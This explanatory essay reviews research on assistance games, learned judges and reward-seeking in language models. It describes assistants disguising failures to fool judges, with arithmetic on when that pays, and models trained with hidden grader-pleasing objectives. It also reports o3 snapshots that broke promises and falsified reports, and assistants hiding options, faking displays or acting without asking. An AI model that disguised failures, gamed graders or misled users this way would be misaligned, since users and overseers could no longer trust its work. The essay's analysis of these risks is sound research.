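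A rater can also overrate a silent log. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent installs Python and may then try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. Suppose success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and each is equally likely, so trying is worth 2 on average. If the rater thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time, not trying appears to be worth 4.5, and the agent learns to do nothing. If she thinks it means success only 10% of the time, the agent learns to print a long log to show that the installation succeeded, even though the user would rather not see one.

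Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting reward models to the choices of a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the theory in all but four cases.

They also tried a fix that is much closer to a proper assistance game. They fitted the reward using a correct model of what the rater saw and believed, instead of assuming that she had seen everything. This produced the optimal policy in three of the four tests where standard RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings weren't enough to determine how much the user valued each kind of success.

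Interpreting ratings more carefully helps, but it requires knowing what each rater believes about the parts she can't see, and sometimes the ratings don't show what the user values. A sampled goal avoids the second problem because the program doesn't need ratings to find out what the user values. But it gives the judge no information about what the assistant did.

### Which learned part sets the score

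A chatbot assistance game has several learned parts, and they don't all create the same risk. Some give the assistant evidence about what the user wants, while others determine how much reward it gets.

| Part | What developers build it from | Evidence or score? | What the assistant can gain from its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of goals | Collected task descriptions, or a model's summaries of real chats | Neither directly: it sets what the user asks for and what the judge checks | It can skip work that the description leaves out |
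| Simulated user | A prompted language model, or one trained on real users' messages | Evidence | It can get hints or cooperation that real people wouldn't provide |
| Judge | A language model with instructions for scoring | Score | It can get credit for work that only looks successful |
| Belief about the goal | Sampled goals and the conversations they produced | The assistant's own reading of the evidence | Nothing, as long as the real goal determines the score |

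Only the judge directly gives the assistant an approval-style incentive. In the earlier example, the assistant offers a £620 trip to a user who wanted to spend less than £500. If it convinces the simulated user that the trip is within budget, its reward stays the same unless she then does something that affects the score. Convincing itself doesn't change its reward either. But if it convinces the judge, its reward goes up even though the trip still costs £620.

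Errors in the goals can cause problems even when the assistant doesn't mislead the judge. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a language model extracts goals by summarising what people seemed to want in recorded conversations. If the summary includes "write a cover letter" but omits that the user hates flattery, a judge may correctly find that a flattering letter fully satisfies the goal the developers set, even though the user wouldn't want it.

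Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that language models prompted to play users often accept wrong answers or give away the right one too early, and that assistants learn to exploit this. But in their own training method, a program compares the assistant's final answer with a reference answer, so a user's blind acceptance earns the assistant nothing by itself. A leaked answer earns full reward, because the assistant can repeat it and be correct. This is a serious fault, since the assistant learns to rely on help that it won't get from real people, but it doesn't involve winning anyone's approval.

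The user's opinion can still affect the score indirectly. The judges in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* receive the goal and the whole conversation. If the user writes "perfect, that's under budget", a judge might take this as evidence that it is. A satisfied user may also end the conversation before the problem becomes obvious. Fooling the user raises the score only because it helps fool the judge, so a judge that checked the prices itself would remove the benefit.

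Some developers use the simulated user as the judge. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the simulated user privately rates each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5, and these ratings become the reward. The simulator has a general description of what the user wants, but the researchers restrict its assessments to things a user could realistically notice, such as formatting or a missed instruction.

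This makes the ratings more realistic, but it also recreates Lang and colleagues' rater, who knows what she wants and sees only part of what she got. The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with people's ratings of 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models that were only instructed to act like users. These correlations are modest, but higher ones wouldn't remove the incentive, because even a simulator that predicted human ratings perfectly would reproduce people's oversights. Training on its ratings would amount to RLHF with an artificial rater.

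Developers have a reason to do it anyway because it saves computation, but the researchers didn't measure whether their assistants had become better at hiding failures.

### When it pays to disguise a failure

To see how good a judge has to be, suppose an assistant solves 60% of its coding tasks. A solved task scores 1 and an admitted failure scores 0, so an honest assistant averages 0.60. The assistant could also wrap each program in code that catches any error and prints a success message. This lowers its score by 0.05 on every task, because it has to write the extra code before it knows whether the program will work.

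Let a be the share of disguised failures that the judge accepts. The assistant's average score with the disguise is

0.60 + 0.40a − 0.05

| Share of disguised failures accepted | Honest score | Score with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 12.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The assistant gains from the disguise when 0.40a is greater than 0.05, or when a is above 12.5%. In general, to prevent this, the judge's acceptance rate has to stay below the loss from the disguise divided by the assistant's failure rate.

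Even if a judge catches four out of five disguised failures, the assistant still scores higher by disguising them. Laidlaw and colleagues' prediction of "less incentive for deception" would be correct in this case, since the advantage of the disguise falls from 0.23 to 0.03 as the share of disguised failures the judge accepts falls from 70% to 20%. Training might take longer to find such a small advantage, or fail to find it because of noise.

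The threshold is lowest on hard tasks. If the assistant solves only 20% of them, disguising failures becomes worthwhile once the judge accepts more than 6.25% of the disguised ones. If it solves 90%, the judge can accept up to half before disguise becomes worthwhile. A judge will probably also find fake solutions to hard problems harder to spot, which makes the lower threshold easier to exceed. If the assistant can wait until it has failed before disguising the result, the threshold is 5% regardless of how often it succeeds.

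Developers could penalize disguised failures. If the judge subtracts a whole point for each one it catches, the threshold in the original example rises from 12.5% to about 56%. That would help a lot without requiring a perfect judge. But the judge would have to tell disguised failures from honest ones, and each time it mislabeled an honest failure as disguised, the assistant would wrongly lose a point.

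By the same arithmetic, overjustification can also raise the assistant's score. Suppose the judge rejects 20% of genuine solutions because it can't tell whether they work, but always accepts them with a long demonstration that takes 0.05 off the score. An honest assistant would average 0.48 without the demonstration and 0.55 with it, so it learns to add the demonstration even if the user has no use for it. Filan suggested that people who worry about their AI's behaviour might welcome some of this, because it keeps them informed. A short demonstration could be well worth the deduction, but the assistant would be rewarded for one that gets the judge to accept the solution, whether or not it tells the user anything useful.

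### Expecting the disguise

Another possible defence is for the judge to anticipate disguises. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world, even if the assistant limits what she sees. If its policy changes between games, she also needs to know how it changes.

Suppose a judge knows that the assistant disguises all its failures. Every program appears to work, but the judge knows that only 60% do, so it gives each one a score of 0.60. The disguise reduces the assistant's reward by 0.05, to an average of 0.55. This is less than the assistant would have received by being honest with a judge who knew it was honest, so the judge's knowledge seems to solve the problem.

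However, reinforcement learning usually compares individual attempts while the judge's expectations stay fixed. If the assistant tries leaving out the disguise, the judge still gives each apparent success 0.60, because it can't distinguish a genuine success from a disguised failure. The assistant succeeds 60% of the time and gets nothing for its failures, so it averages 0.36. The disguise therefore still scores higher, even though the judge's estimate of how often the assistant succeeds is accurate. To avoid this, the judge would have to detect each change of policy and adjust its scores at once, or have some way to check whether a success message is true.

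### What the judge needs besides the goal

In Minecraft, the program needs both the blueprint and the finished grid to compute the reward, and it has both. The blueprint wouldn't help if the program had to rely on the assistant's description of the house. The chatbot proposal clearly gives the judge the goal, but the state in that game consists of the messages, so the judge has access to the outcome only if the messages include it.

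A judge that sees only the chat can assess a poem, because the whole poem is there. If the user wants a trip for less than £500, the judge can add up the prices in the chat and catch an assistant that describes a £620 total as £480, but not one that invents a lower hotel price to bring the total down to £480. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a judge as powerful as the assistant, but a more powerful judge with the same transcript still couldn't check what the hotel charges, and a weaker one that could look up the price would do better.

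The same applies when an assistant edits files, runs experiments or books appointments and then reports back. The judge needs access to the files, the experimental records or the calendar, as well as the description of what the user wanted. Hidden tests provide some of this access for code because they run the program and check its output, so the assistant can't pass them by announcing success. This objection therefore applies much less to Laidlaw and colleagues' coding assistant than to their general chatbot.

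## The view that training cannot guarantee assistance-style reasoning

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who linked assistance games to POMDPs, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come from scaled-up deep learning, and he doesn't think assistance games would make such a system safe. His objection would apply even if developers removed the assistant's approval-style incentive by building a perfect judge, one that knew the goal, saw everything that happened and never made a mistake. He still thinks assistance games are a great framework and that most of the usual reasons for doubting them are bad.

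### A search over programs

Shah describes deep learning as a search over programs for one that scores well in training. The intelligent part is the learned program rather than the search, so the program would have to reason as the game's ideal assistant does, by staying uncertain about what people want and reducing that uncertainty as it observes them.

Developers have no way to specify that a program uses assistance-style reasoning. They can only constrain what the program does on its training inputs, and many different programs behave the same way on those inputs. Some of them maintain and update a belief about the user's goal, while others produce the same behaviour for other reasons. Shah says that anyone who tries to solve this problem returns to many of the questions that other alignment researchers already work on.

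He would be much more enthusiastic about assistance games if AGI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, where programmers could write in the uncertainty about rewards themselves. Assistance games also need explicit probability distributions over huge spaces of possible rewards, and he expects AGI to arrive before researchers have good ways to build those distributions. AssistanceZero does this in Minecraft by predicting each location separately, but it is much less clear how to divide up what someone wants from a conversation.

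Shah also raises the possibility that safety margins are narrow. If the assistant's model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences is slightly wrong, it may settle on a slightly wrong goal, and a powerful enough system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing it. More evidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a coding assistant expects users who want speed to ask about running time in 60% of tasks, and users who want readable code to ask in 50%. In fact, users who want readable code ask in 56%. If the assistant starts out undecided and sees a user who wants readable code ask in 560 of 1,000 tasks, it will end up about 98% sure that she wants speed.

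Shah isn't sure how serious this problem is. An assistant would need a very bad model of people to conclude that they don't mind being murdered, given how much evidence shows that they do. It could also learn from what people say, so the coding assistant could ask. If narrow margins were the only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games.

### How a correct score can teach the wrong goal

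Researchers have seen networks learn the wrong goal even when the score used in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases where a network stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In the paper, a network "pursues" a goal if its behaviour fits that goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

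One of their examples resembles an assistance game. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know, alongside a partner that does. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses it for each incorrect one. By the end of training it usually gets the order right on its first try, apparently because it has learned to work out the order from its partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed anyway and kept losing reward, even though it could see the losses. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training had worked just as well as finding the right order.

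In another example, the researchers showed Gopher, a language model, ten dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Gopher picked this up from examples in its prompt, not from rewards. Still, an assistant may ask clarifying questions just because it has learned that questions come before answers, not because it is uncertain about what the user wants.

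More varied training sometimes fixes the problem. In one of the researchers' games, an agent scores points for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always faced monsters, and in longer games they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had practised without monsters and went back to collecting apples.

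### Serving the goal and pleasing the scorer

A network trained on an assistance game might learn to serve the user's goal, or it might learn to produce whatever the scorer accepts. If the scorer never makes a mistake, the two aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

Two assistants that behave the same way in training can behave differently afterwards. Suppose a coding assistant is trained on hidden tests that cover everything users care about, including how the code handles an empty file. If it learned to serve users, it will handle empty files for a real user because she would want it to, but if it learned to pass whatever checks it expects, it may notice that she only tries three examples and leave the empty-file bug in.

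More varied training fixed the shield problem, but it wouldn't clearly fix this one. When the monsters are gone, a correct score is higher for apples than for shields, so training can teach the difference. But serving the goal and pleasing the scorer differ in training only when the scorer makes a mistake. If the network predicts the scorer accurately, pleasing the scorer then earns more, so the score never favours the aim that developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about why the aim of pleasing the scorer may be hard to train away.

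A network will not necessarily learn to please the scorer. AssistanceZero would gain little from modeling a scorer, since predicting the house is enough. Language models are more worrying because their pretraining data probably includes a great deal about tests, graders and reward models.

### Can developers look inside?

If developers can't tell from a network's behaviour which aim it has learned, they could try inspecting the network. AssistanceZero seems well suited to this because its goal head explicitly predicts the blueprint. During search, a human-written procedure uses this prediction to choose actions, so changing the prediction can change what the assistant builds. This is fairly close to the explicit planning that Shah favours.

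However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the assistant did just as well without the search. Without it, the assistant acts on the policy head alone, so a developer could replace the goal head's output with a different house and the assistant would build the same thing. The two heads share a network, so the policy head may well rely on much the same information about the house, but the goal head's output doesn't prove that it does. Developers could keep the search running to make sure that the goal prediction affects the assistant's actions, but this would take extra computation. An ordinary language model has no goal head.

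Researchers have also tried to find hidden aims in language models. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have these biases and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others it had never practised. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that the model believed reward models liked them, so the researchers concluded that it had learned to do whatever it thought would score well. They also trained it not to admit that it had this aim.

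Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three worked out what it was doing, and one researcher on the fastest team did so in 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams found the documents that taught the model about the biases, and a simple search for text about unintended AI behaviour turned up the same documents. If a model picked up this aim through ordinary reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents.

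Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), holding back five of the biases. The model learned to exploit the held-back biases too when they trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses, but it generalised less well when they trained it only to imitate the high-scoring ones. This fits Shah's argument, since both methods encouraged the same behaviour but the models learned different things.

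After further training to conceal its aim, the Llama model almost never revealed it, even under persistent questioning. But the researchers found one internal feature, a pattern in the network's activity, that appeared when the model exploited several unrelated biases. The feature also responds to ordinary technical text. The researchers didn't have teams of auditors investigate this model, so they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped anyone identify the aim.

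The two experiments show that a language model can learn to please its scorer and that researchers can sometimes detect this. They give little evidence of how often models learn this behavior, because the researchers deliberately trained it into them. Real audits can also miss serious problems of other kinds. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

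### Does the aim arise by itself?

The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's o3, a language model trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. Over this period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model suspected it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. It also reasoned more about how its work would be scored, and it searched more often for a grader. In one test, this kind of reasoning became steadily more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

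A model can think about its grader without doing what the grader wants. To measure whether it does, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then compared how often each copy wrote list comprehensions:

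gap = (rate when the grader favours them and users don't) − (rate when users favour them and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive if a model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model that aimed to help users might have treated it as their preference too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots from the same o3 run. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots favored the grader more, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed much less across snapshots when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

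Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

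| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

This is fairly strong evidence that a model can start to favour its grader without anyone intending to teach it to. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short coding tasks. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but not always. On three of four tests, a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training.

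Safety training may also change how models behave and reason. In the test with regulatory reports, OpenAI's researchers found that o3 falsified them 95.2% of the time late in its capabilities training, compared with 0.7% in the released version. The share of responses in which it reasoned about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing such thoughts down. In a test with an impossible coding task, that share fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

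The o3 run wasn't an assistance game, and the grader in the documents is a program that scores code, not a person the model might win over. An assistance game would train the assistant on many different goals, and for each, working out what the scorer will accept would be a good way to earn reward. That could encourage the same tendency, but Højmark and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained this way.

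### How much a better judge would help

Shah's argument gives people who worry about learned judges no reason to stop trying to remove the judges' mistakes. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. In a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one trick. Training with an exploitable judge may therefore lead an assistant to care about judges in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise notes that developers can specify a goal badly and the AI can then generalise it badly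 too.

The disagreement is over whether removing the grader's mistakes would be enough to guarantee assistance-style reasoning. While training o3, OpenAI's researchers saw very little successful cheating, yet the model increasingly sided with its grader. So a model may start to side with its grader without many chances to cheat, although o3's graders could have had flaws that nobody noticed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work by Højmark and colleagues, warns that even with a perfect grader, a model could behave badly where nobody is grading it.

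If a judge catches every disguised failure, an assistant gains nothing by disguising them and will probably learn to stop. It may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned only that this judge catches disguises. In the second case, it could start disguising failures again when it works for a user who can't check the code it writes.

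## How much concealment an exactly solved game already permits

Learned parts can bring back an incentive to deceive only if the exact game had removed it. In the paperclip and Minecraft games, the human can see everything that happens, so the assistant has little to conceal. Emmons and colleagues study *partially observable* assistance games, in which each player sees only part of the world and the assistant can affect what the human sees. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal, and pursues it perfectly, would ever hide anything from her.

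### When the best assistant reveals errors

In one of their examples, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can switch logging on first. Afterwards the human decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't, and both players get 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and they average 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though half the time the log will show a failure.

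In Lang and colleagues' version of the CUDA task, the agent learned through RLHF to hide failures from a trusting rater. The log affected how she scored the agent in that version, whereas here it affects what she does next.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the human observes everything the assistant observes, the game always has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with what she sees.

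### What counts as interference

An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone who didn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but couldn't produce the first from the second. For example, a full error log is more informative than the same log without warnings, because anyone can delete the warnings, but someone who sees only the shortened log can't reliably restore them.

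An assistant that skips a diagnostic test to save time isn't interfering, because running the test would take time it could use for other work. But deleting warnings is interference whatever the assistant's reasons, even if the human doesn't end up believing anything false.

### Hiding options to pass on advice

Suppose the human asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Only the assistant can tell which ones work. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She then picks one, and both players get 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

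If four versions are available and only one works, a human who picks at random from the full list earns 0.25 on average. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, she earns 1. Emmons and colleagues prove that in this game every optimal pair of policies involves removing versions. The human can take the shortened list at face value and still choose well.

The incentive disappears if the assistant can tell her which version works. The proof assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can write to their users, because reading takes time and people can misunderstand what they read.

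They also point out that if the human knows the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can identify the ones that will from the shorter list but not from the full one. Each removal counts as interference when considered as a single action, but the policy as a whole doesn't. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the level of whole policies. Roughly, if a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the assistant could switch to it, and the human could ignore the extra information and act as before, so the pair would earn just as much.

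This theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't rule out other optimal policy pairs in which the assistant interferes, and it lets the human adjust her policy to suit the assistant's.

### Faking a choice to learn a preference

The next example involves showing the human something false. She has to choose between two computers on a cluster, one with an ordinary processor (CPU) made by Intel and one with a CPU made by AMD. She slightly prefers one brand, but she cares much more about whether she uses machines with CPUs or machines with graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant doesn't know which type she prefers, and it will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for her.

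Getting the right brand is worth 1, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. Suppose she always picks whatever looks best at the moment, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer either type. If it shows her the real options, she gets her favourite brand, but the assistant learns nothing about the later choice and guesses right half the time, so they average 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine, it learns from her choice which type she prefers. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant chooses correctly later, so they average 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

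The assistant's best response is to fake the choice, which counts as interference even at the level of whole policies. The theorem still holds because the game has another optimal pair of policies without interference. In that pair, the human picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, regardless of brand. This pair also earns 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because the two players would have to agree on the code beforehand.

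If the human can message the assistant, the assistant has no need to fake anything. She can say which type she prefers and then choose her favourite brand, for a total of 11. Asking her is an obvious solution for a single decision, but the researchers have in mind assistants that make many decisions, and constant questions would be a nuisance.

Optimal human play can be more natural than the code in this example. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies a human and a robot that build one of two shapes from blocks. After the first two blocks, placing the next one at the side is the only sensible move for shape A, but for shape B it is as good as placing it on top. Suppose the robot thinks shape A is 25% likely and assumes that the human doesn't consider how it will interpret her move. She can't stop it from building shape B, because even a block at the side raises its belief in shape A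 only to 40%. If the robot instead expects her to signal her goal, it builds shape A after she places a block at the side, because someone who wanted shape B would have built upward. But this requires her to think about how the robot will interpret her, and the result covers only games where such signals can settle the goal in one step.

### Hiding how little is at stake

In the third kind of case, neither player has private information, but the human makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues describe her choices with the Boltzmann model, the same kind of formula that RLHF applies to raters. When two options differ in value by v, she picks the better one with probability σ(βv), so she makes more mistakes when v is smaller.

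Suppose she has to run a command with one of two flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only tells her which flag is better. With the summary, she treats the right flag as worth its average of 4. With β = 1, the average rewards are:

- **Manual:** ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) ≈ 3.86
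- **Summary:** 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93

The assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary. Emmons and colleagues explain this by saying that a long manual page is easier to misread, but page length doesn't appear in the calculation. The manual does worse because half the time she learns from it that the choice hardly matters, and she then picks the wrong flag 27% of the time. She stays careful with the summary because it hides how little is at stake.

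They prove that for any β there is a game in which the assistant should interfere for this reason, but whether it should do so in a given game depends on β. With β = 0.1, the manual yields about 2.60 here and the summary about 2.39, because a human this erratic needs to know when a lot is at stake.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game where hiding information has both benefits and costs. The human chooses one of five products. Each has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products, and it can hide products from her. She chooses among the visible products according to the Boltzmann model, without considering why the others are missing.

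The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting, varying how reliably the human chooses, how many products the assistant knows about and how many it hides. The extreme cases have exact solutions. In the table below, a random human is equally likely to pick any visible product, and a reliable one always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute. The assistant hides the products whose second attribute it expects to be lowest.

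| Products hidden | Random human, assistant knows about 2 | Reliable human, assistant knows about 2 | Reliable human, assistant knows about 0 | Reliable human, assistant knows about 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The simulations show the same pattern. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, effectively choosing for her, even when it knows less than she does. If she is more reliable, it should hide fewer, because hiding a product wastes what she knows about it. The assistant should also hide more when it has more private information, and nothing when it has none.

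This is one small artificial game in which the human can't talk to the assistant or learn from what it hides. The researchers list tests with real people as future work.

### Acting without asking

Private information can also lead an assistant to act without the human's approval. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, the robot always does best to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each player see something the other can't.

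In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is for the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

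If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking her, although both want the same thing.

Giving the human more information doesn't necessarily help. In another version of the example, the assistant asks less often when she can see her full version number than when she can see only its first digit. But if the assistant can tell her everything it observes, there is an optimal pair in which it always asks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses an adapted version of this game with separate rewards meant to guarantee that the agent accepts shutdown, including a penalty for moves that permanently remove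 future options.

The AI can reveal information by asking a question. In the file example, a human who knows the AI's policy can infer from a question that the code is for the newer version. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a request for oversight can reveal exactly what the AI has seen, so the human knows to switch it off. Both inferences depend on knowing when the AI would have asked.

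### If the user doesn't know the policy

Emmons and colleagues write about "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs. Things she thinks are 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference leaves her less certain but not systematically wrong.

In the cluster example, suppose that half the time one of the machines has GPUs, and half the time neither does and the assistant fakes one. A human who knows this and sees a GPU machine on her screen will think there is a 50% chance that it is real. A human who trusts the screen will be certain that it is real, and will be wrong half the time. The assistant's policy and reward are the same in both cases, but most people would say that it had deceived the second human.

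Users of a trained network are usually closer to the second human. Its policy is encoded in billions of learned numbers, and even its developers can't predict what it will do in every situation. Emmons and colleagues note that a human can rely on a probability distribution over possible policies instead, as long as that distribution is calibrated. Someone who has used an assistant for years might have a reasonable idea of how often it leaves things out, but a new user wouldn't, and an update could make the experienced user's estimate wrong.

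Garber and colleagues study a human who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask. They show that giving such a human more information can lead to worse results, even if the assistant responds to her as well as it can. An assistant that could choose what to show her might then have a reason to show her less.

The way developers train large systems makes this more relevant. The reassuring theorems about whole policies apply to optimal pairs, in which the human adapts to the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues' frozen simulated user doesn't adapt her policy to the assistant or choose her actions to teach it, much like the human in the cluster example. This does no harm in Minecraft, because the assistant can't change what she sees. But if developers trained an assistant this way for a task where it controlled the user's screen, even a perfect best response might include false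 displays.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users about any interference and let them override it. With a note such as "six incompatible versions hidden" and a button to show them, the human would know the relevant part of the policy without having to understand the network.

### Where the reward comes from

Another assumption of the exact game is that the assistant can learn from the reward. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse, the human sees her goal for the round and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant observes this reward but not the goal, so it can't work out what a different response would have earned.

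Their assistant keeps a separate learning program for each action the human can take, and it needs no model of people. When she takes an action, that action's program picks the response and learns from the reward. The human's algorithm plans for both players and changes its plan only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The benchmark is about 63% of the best pair's reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total shortfall from it over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the bound on the average shortfall per round halves when they play 16 times as long. If the two agree in advance on a code for signalling changes of plan, the bound halves when they play four times as long.

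The theory contains no human judgement, and the proof treats the reward as a correct number that arrives after each round. A program that sampled the goal can supply that number, but with a real user, developers would probably have to rely on her ratings or behaviour. If she gives a 1 to a program whose errors she hasn't noticed, the algorithm learns from that 1, and the guarantee applies to her ratings rather than to what she got.

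The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each goal in response to earlier rounds, there are games where the human has only two actions and any pair of learning algorithms loses at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant has no private information, and so no reason to hide options as a way of giving advice. The researchers leave the case where it does have private information to future work.

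### Concealment that helps and concealment that only looks good

Hiding incompatible versions, faking a choice of machines and withholding the size of the stakes each raise the real reward in their examples, so they don't meet the definition of an approval-style incentive. They result from the framework itself, so a developer who solved the game exactly would still get an assistant that did these things whenever they helped. Better communication would remove only some of the reasons for them.

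The exact game doesn't reward deceptive inflation, which is hiding a failure so that the work looks better. Deceptive inflation raises the score only if the score depends on what somebody believes about the outcome, so the incentive for it comes from the approximation. Errors in the human model can also lead to concealment that the exact game wouldn't reward. For example, an assistant trained with β = 1 would give the summary to a person whose β is 0.1, although she would do better with the manual.

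The false display of GPU machines is harder to classify, because the user may object to it even though it gets her better machines. Garber and colleagues note that the payoff in such a game may not capture everything the human cares about. In the cluster example, faking the choice gains 4.5 points. If being misled harms her by more than that, an assistant that solved the game exactly, with the harm included in the payoff, would show her the real machines. A reward based on a set of tests or a short task description would probably omit that harm, and the assistant would go on misleading her.

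Concealment alone doesn't show that an assistant's training rewards approval. To check, developers who sampled the goal and can measure the real outcome can run the same task with the concealment blocked. If the real outcome gets worse, the concealment was helping the user. If the score falls but the real outcome doesn't get worse, the assistant was being rewarded for how its work looked.

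## Whether a judge that knows the goal can still be fooled

Laidlaw and colleagues expect a judge that knows the user's goal to weaken the incentive to deceive, while sceptics expect the assistant to win the judge's approval instead. The user also knows her own goal, so what she and the judge can each see matters more than whether they know the goal.

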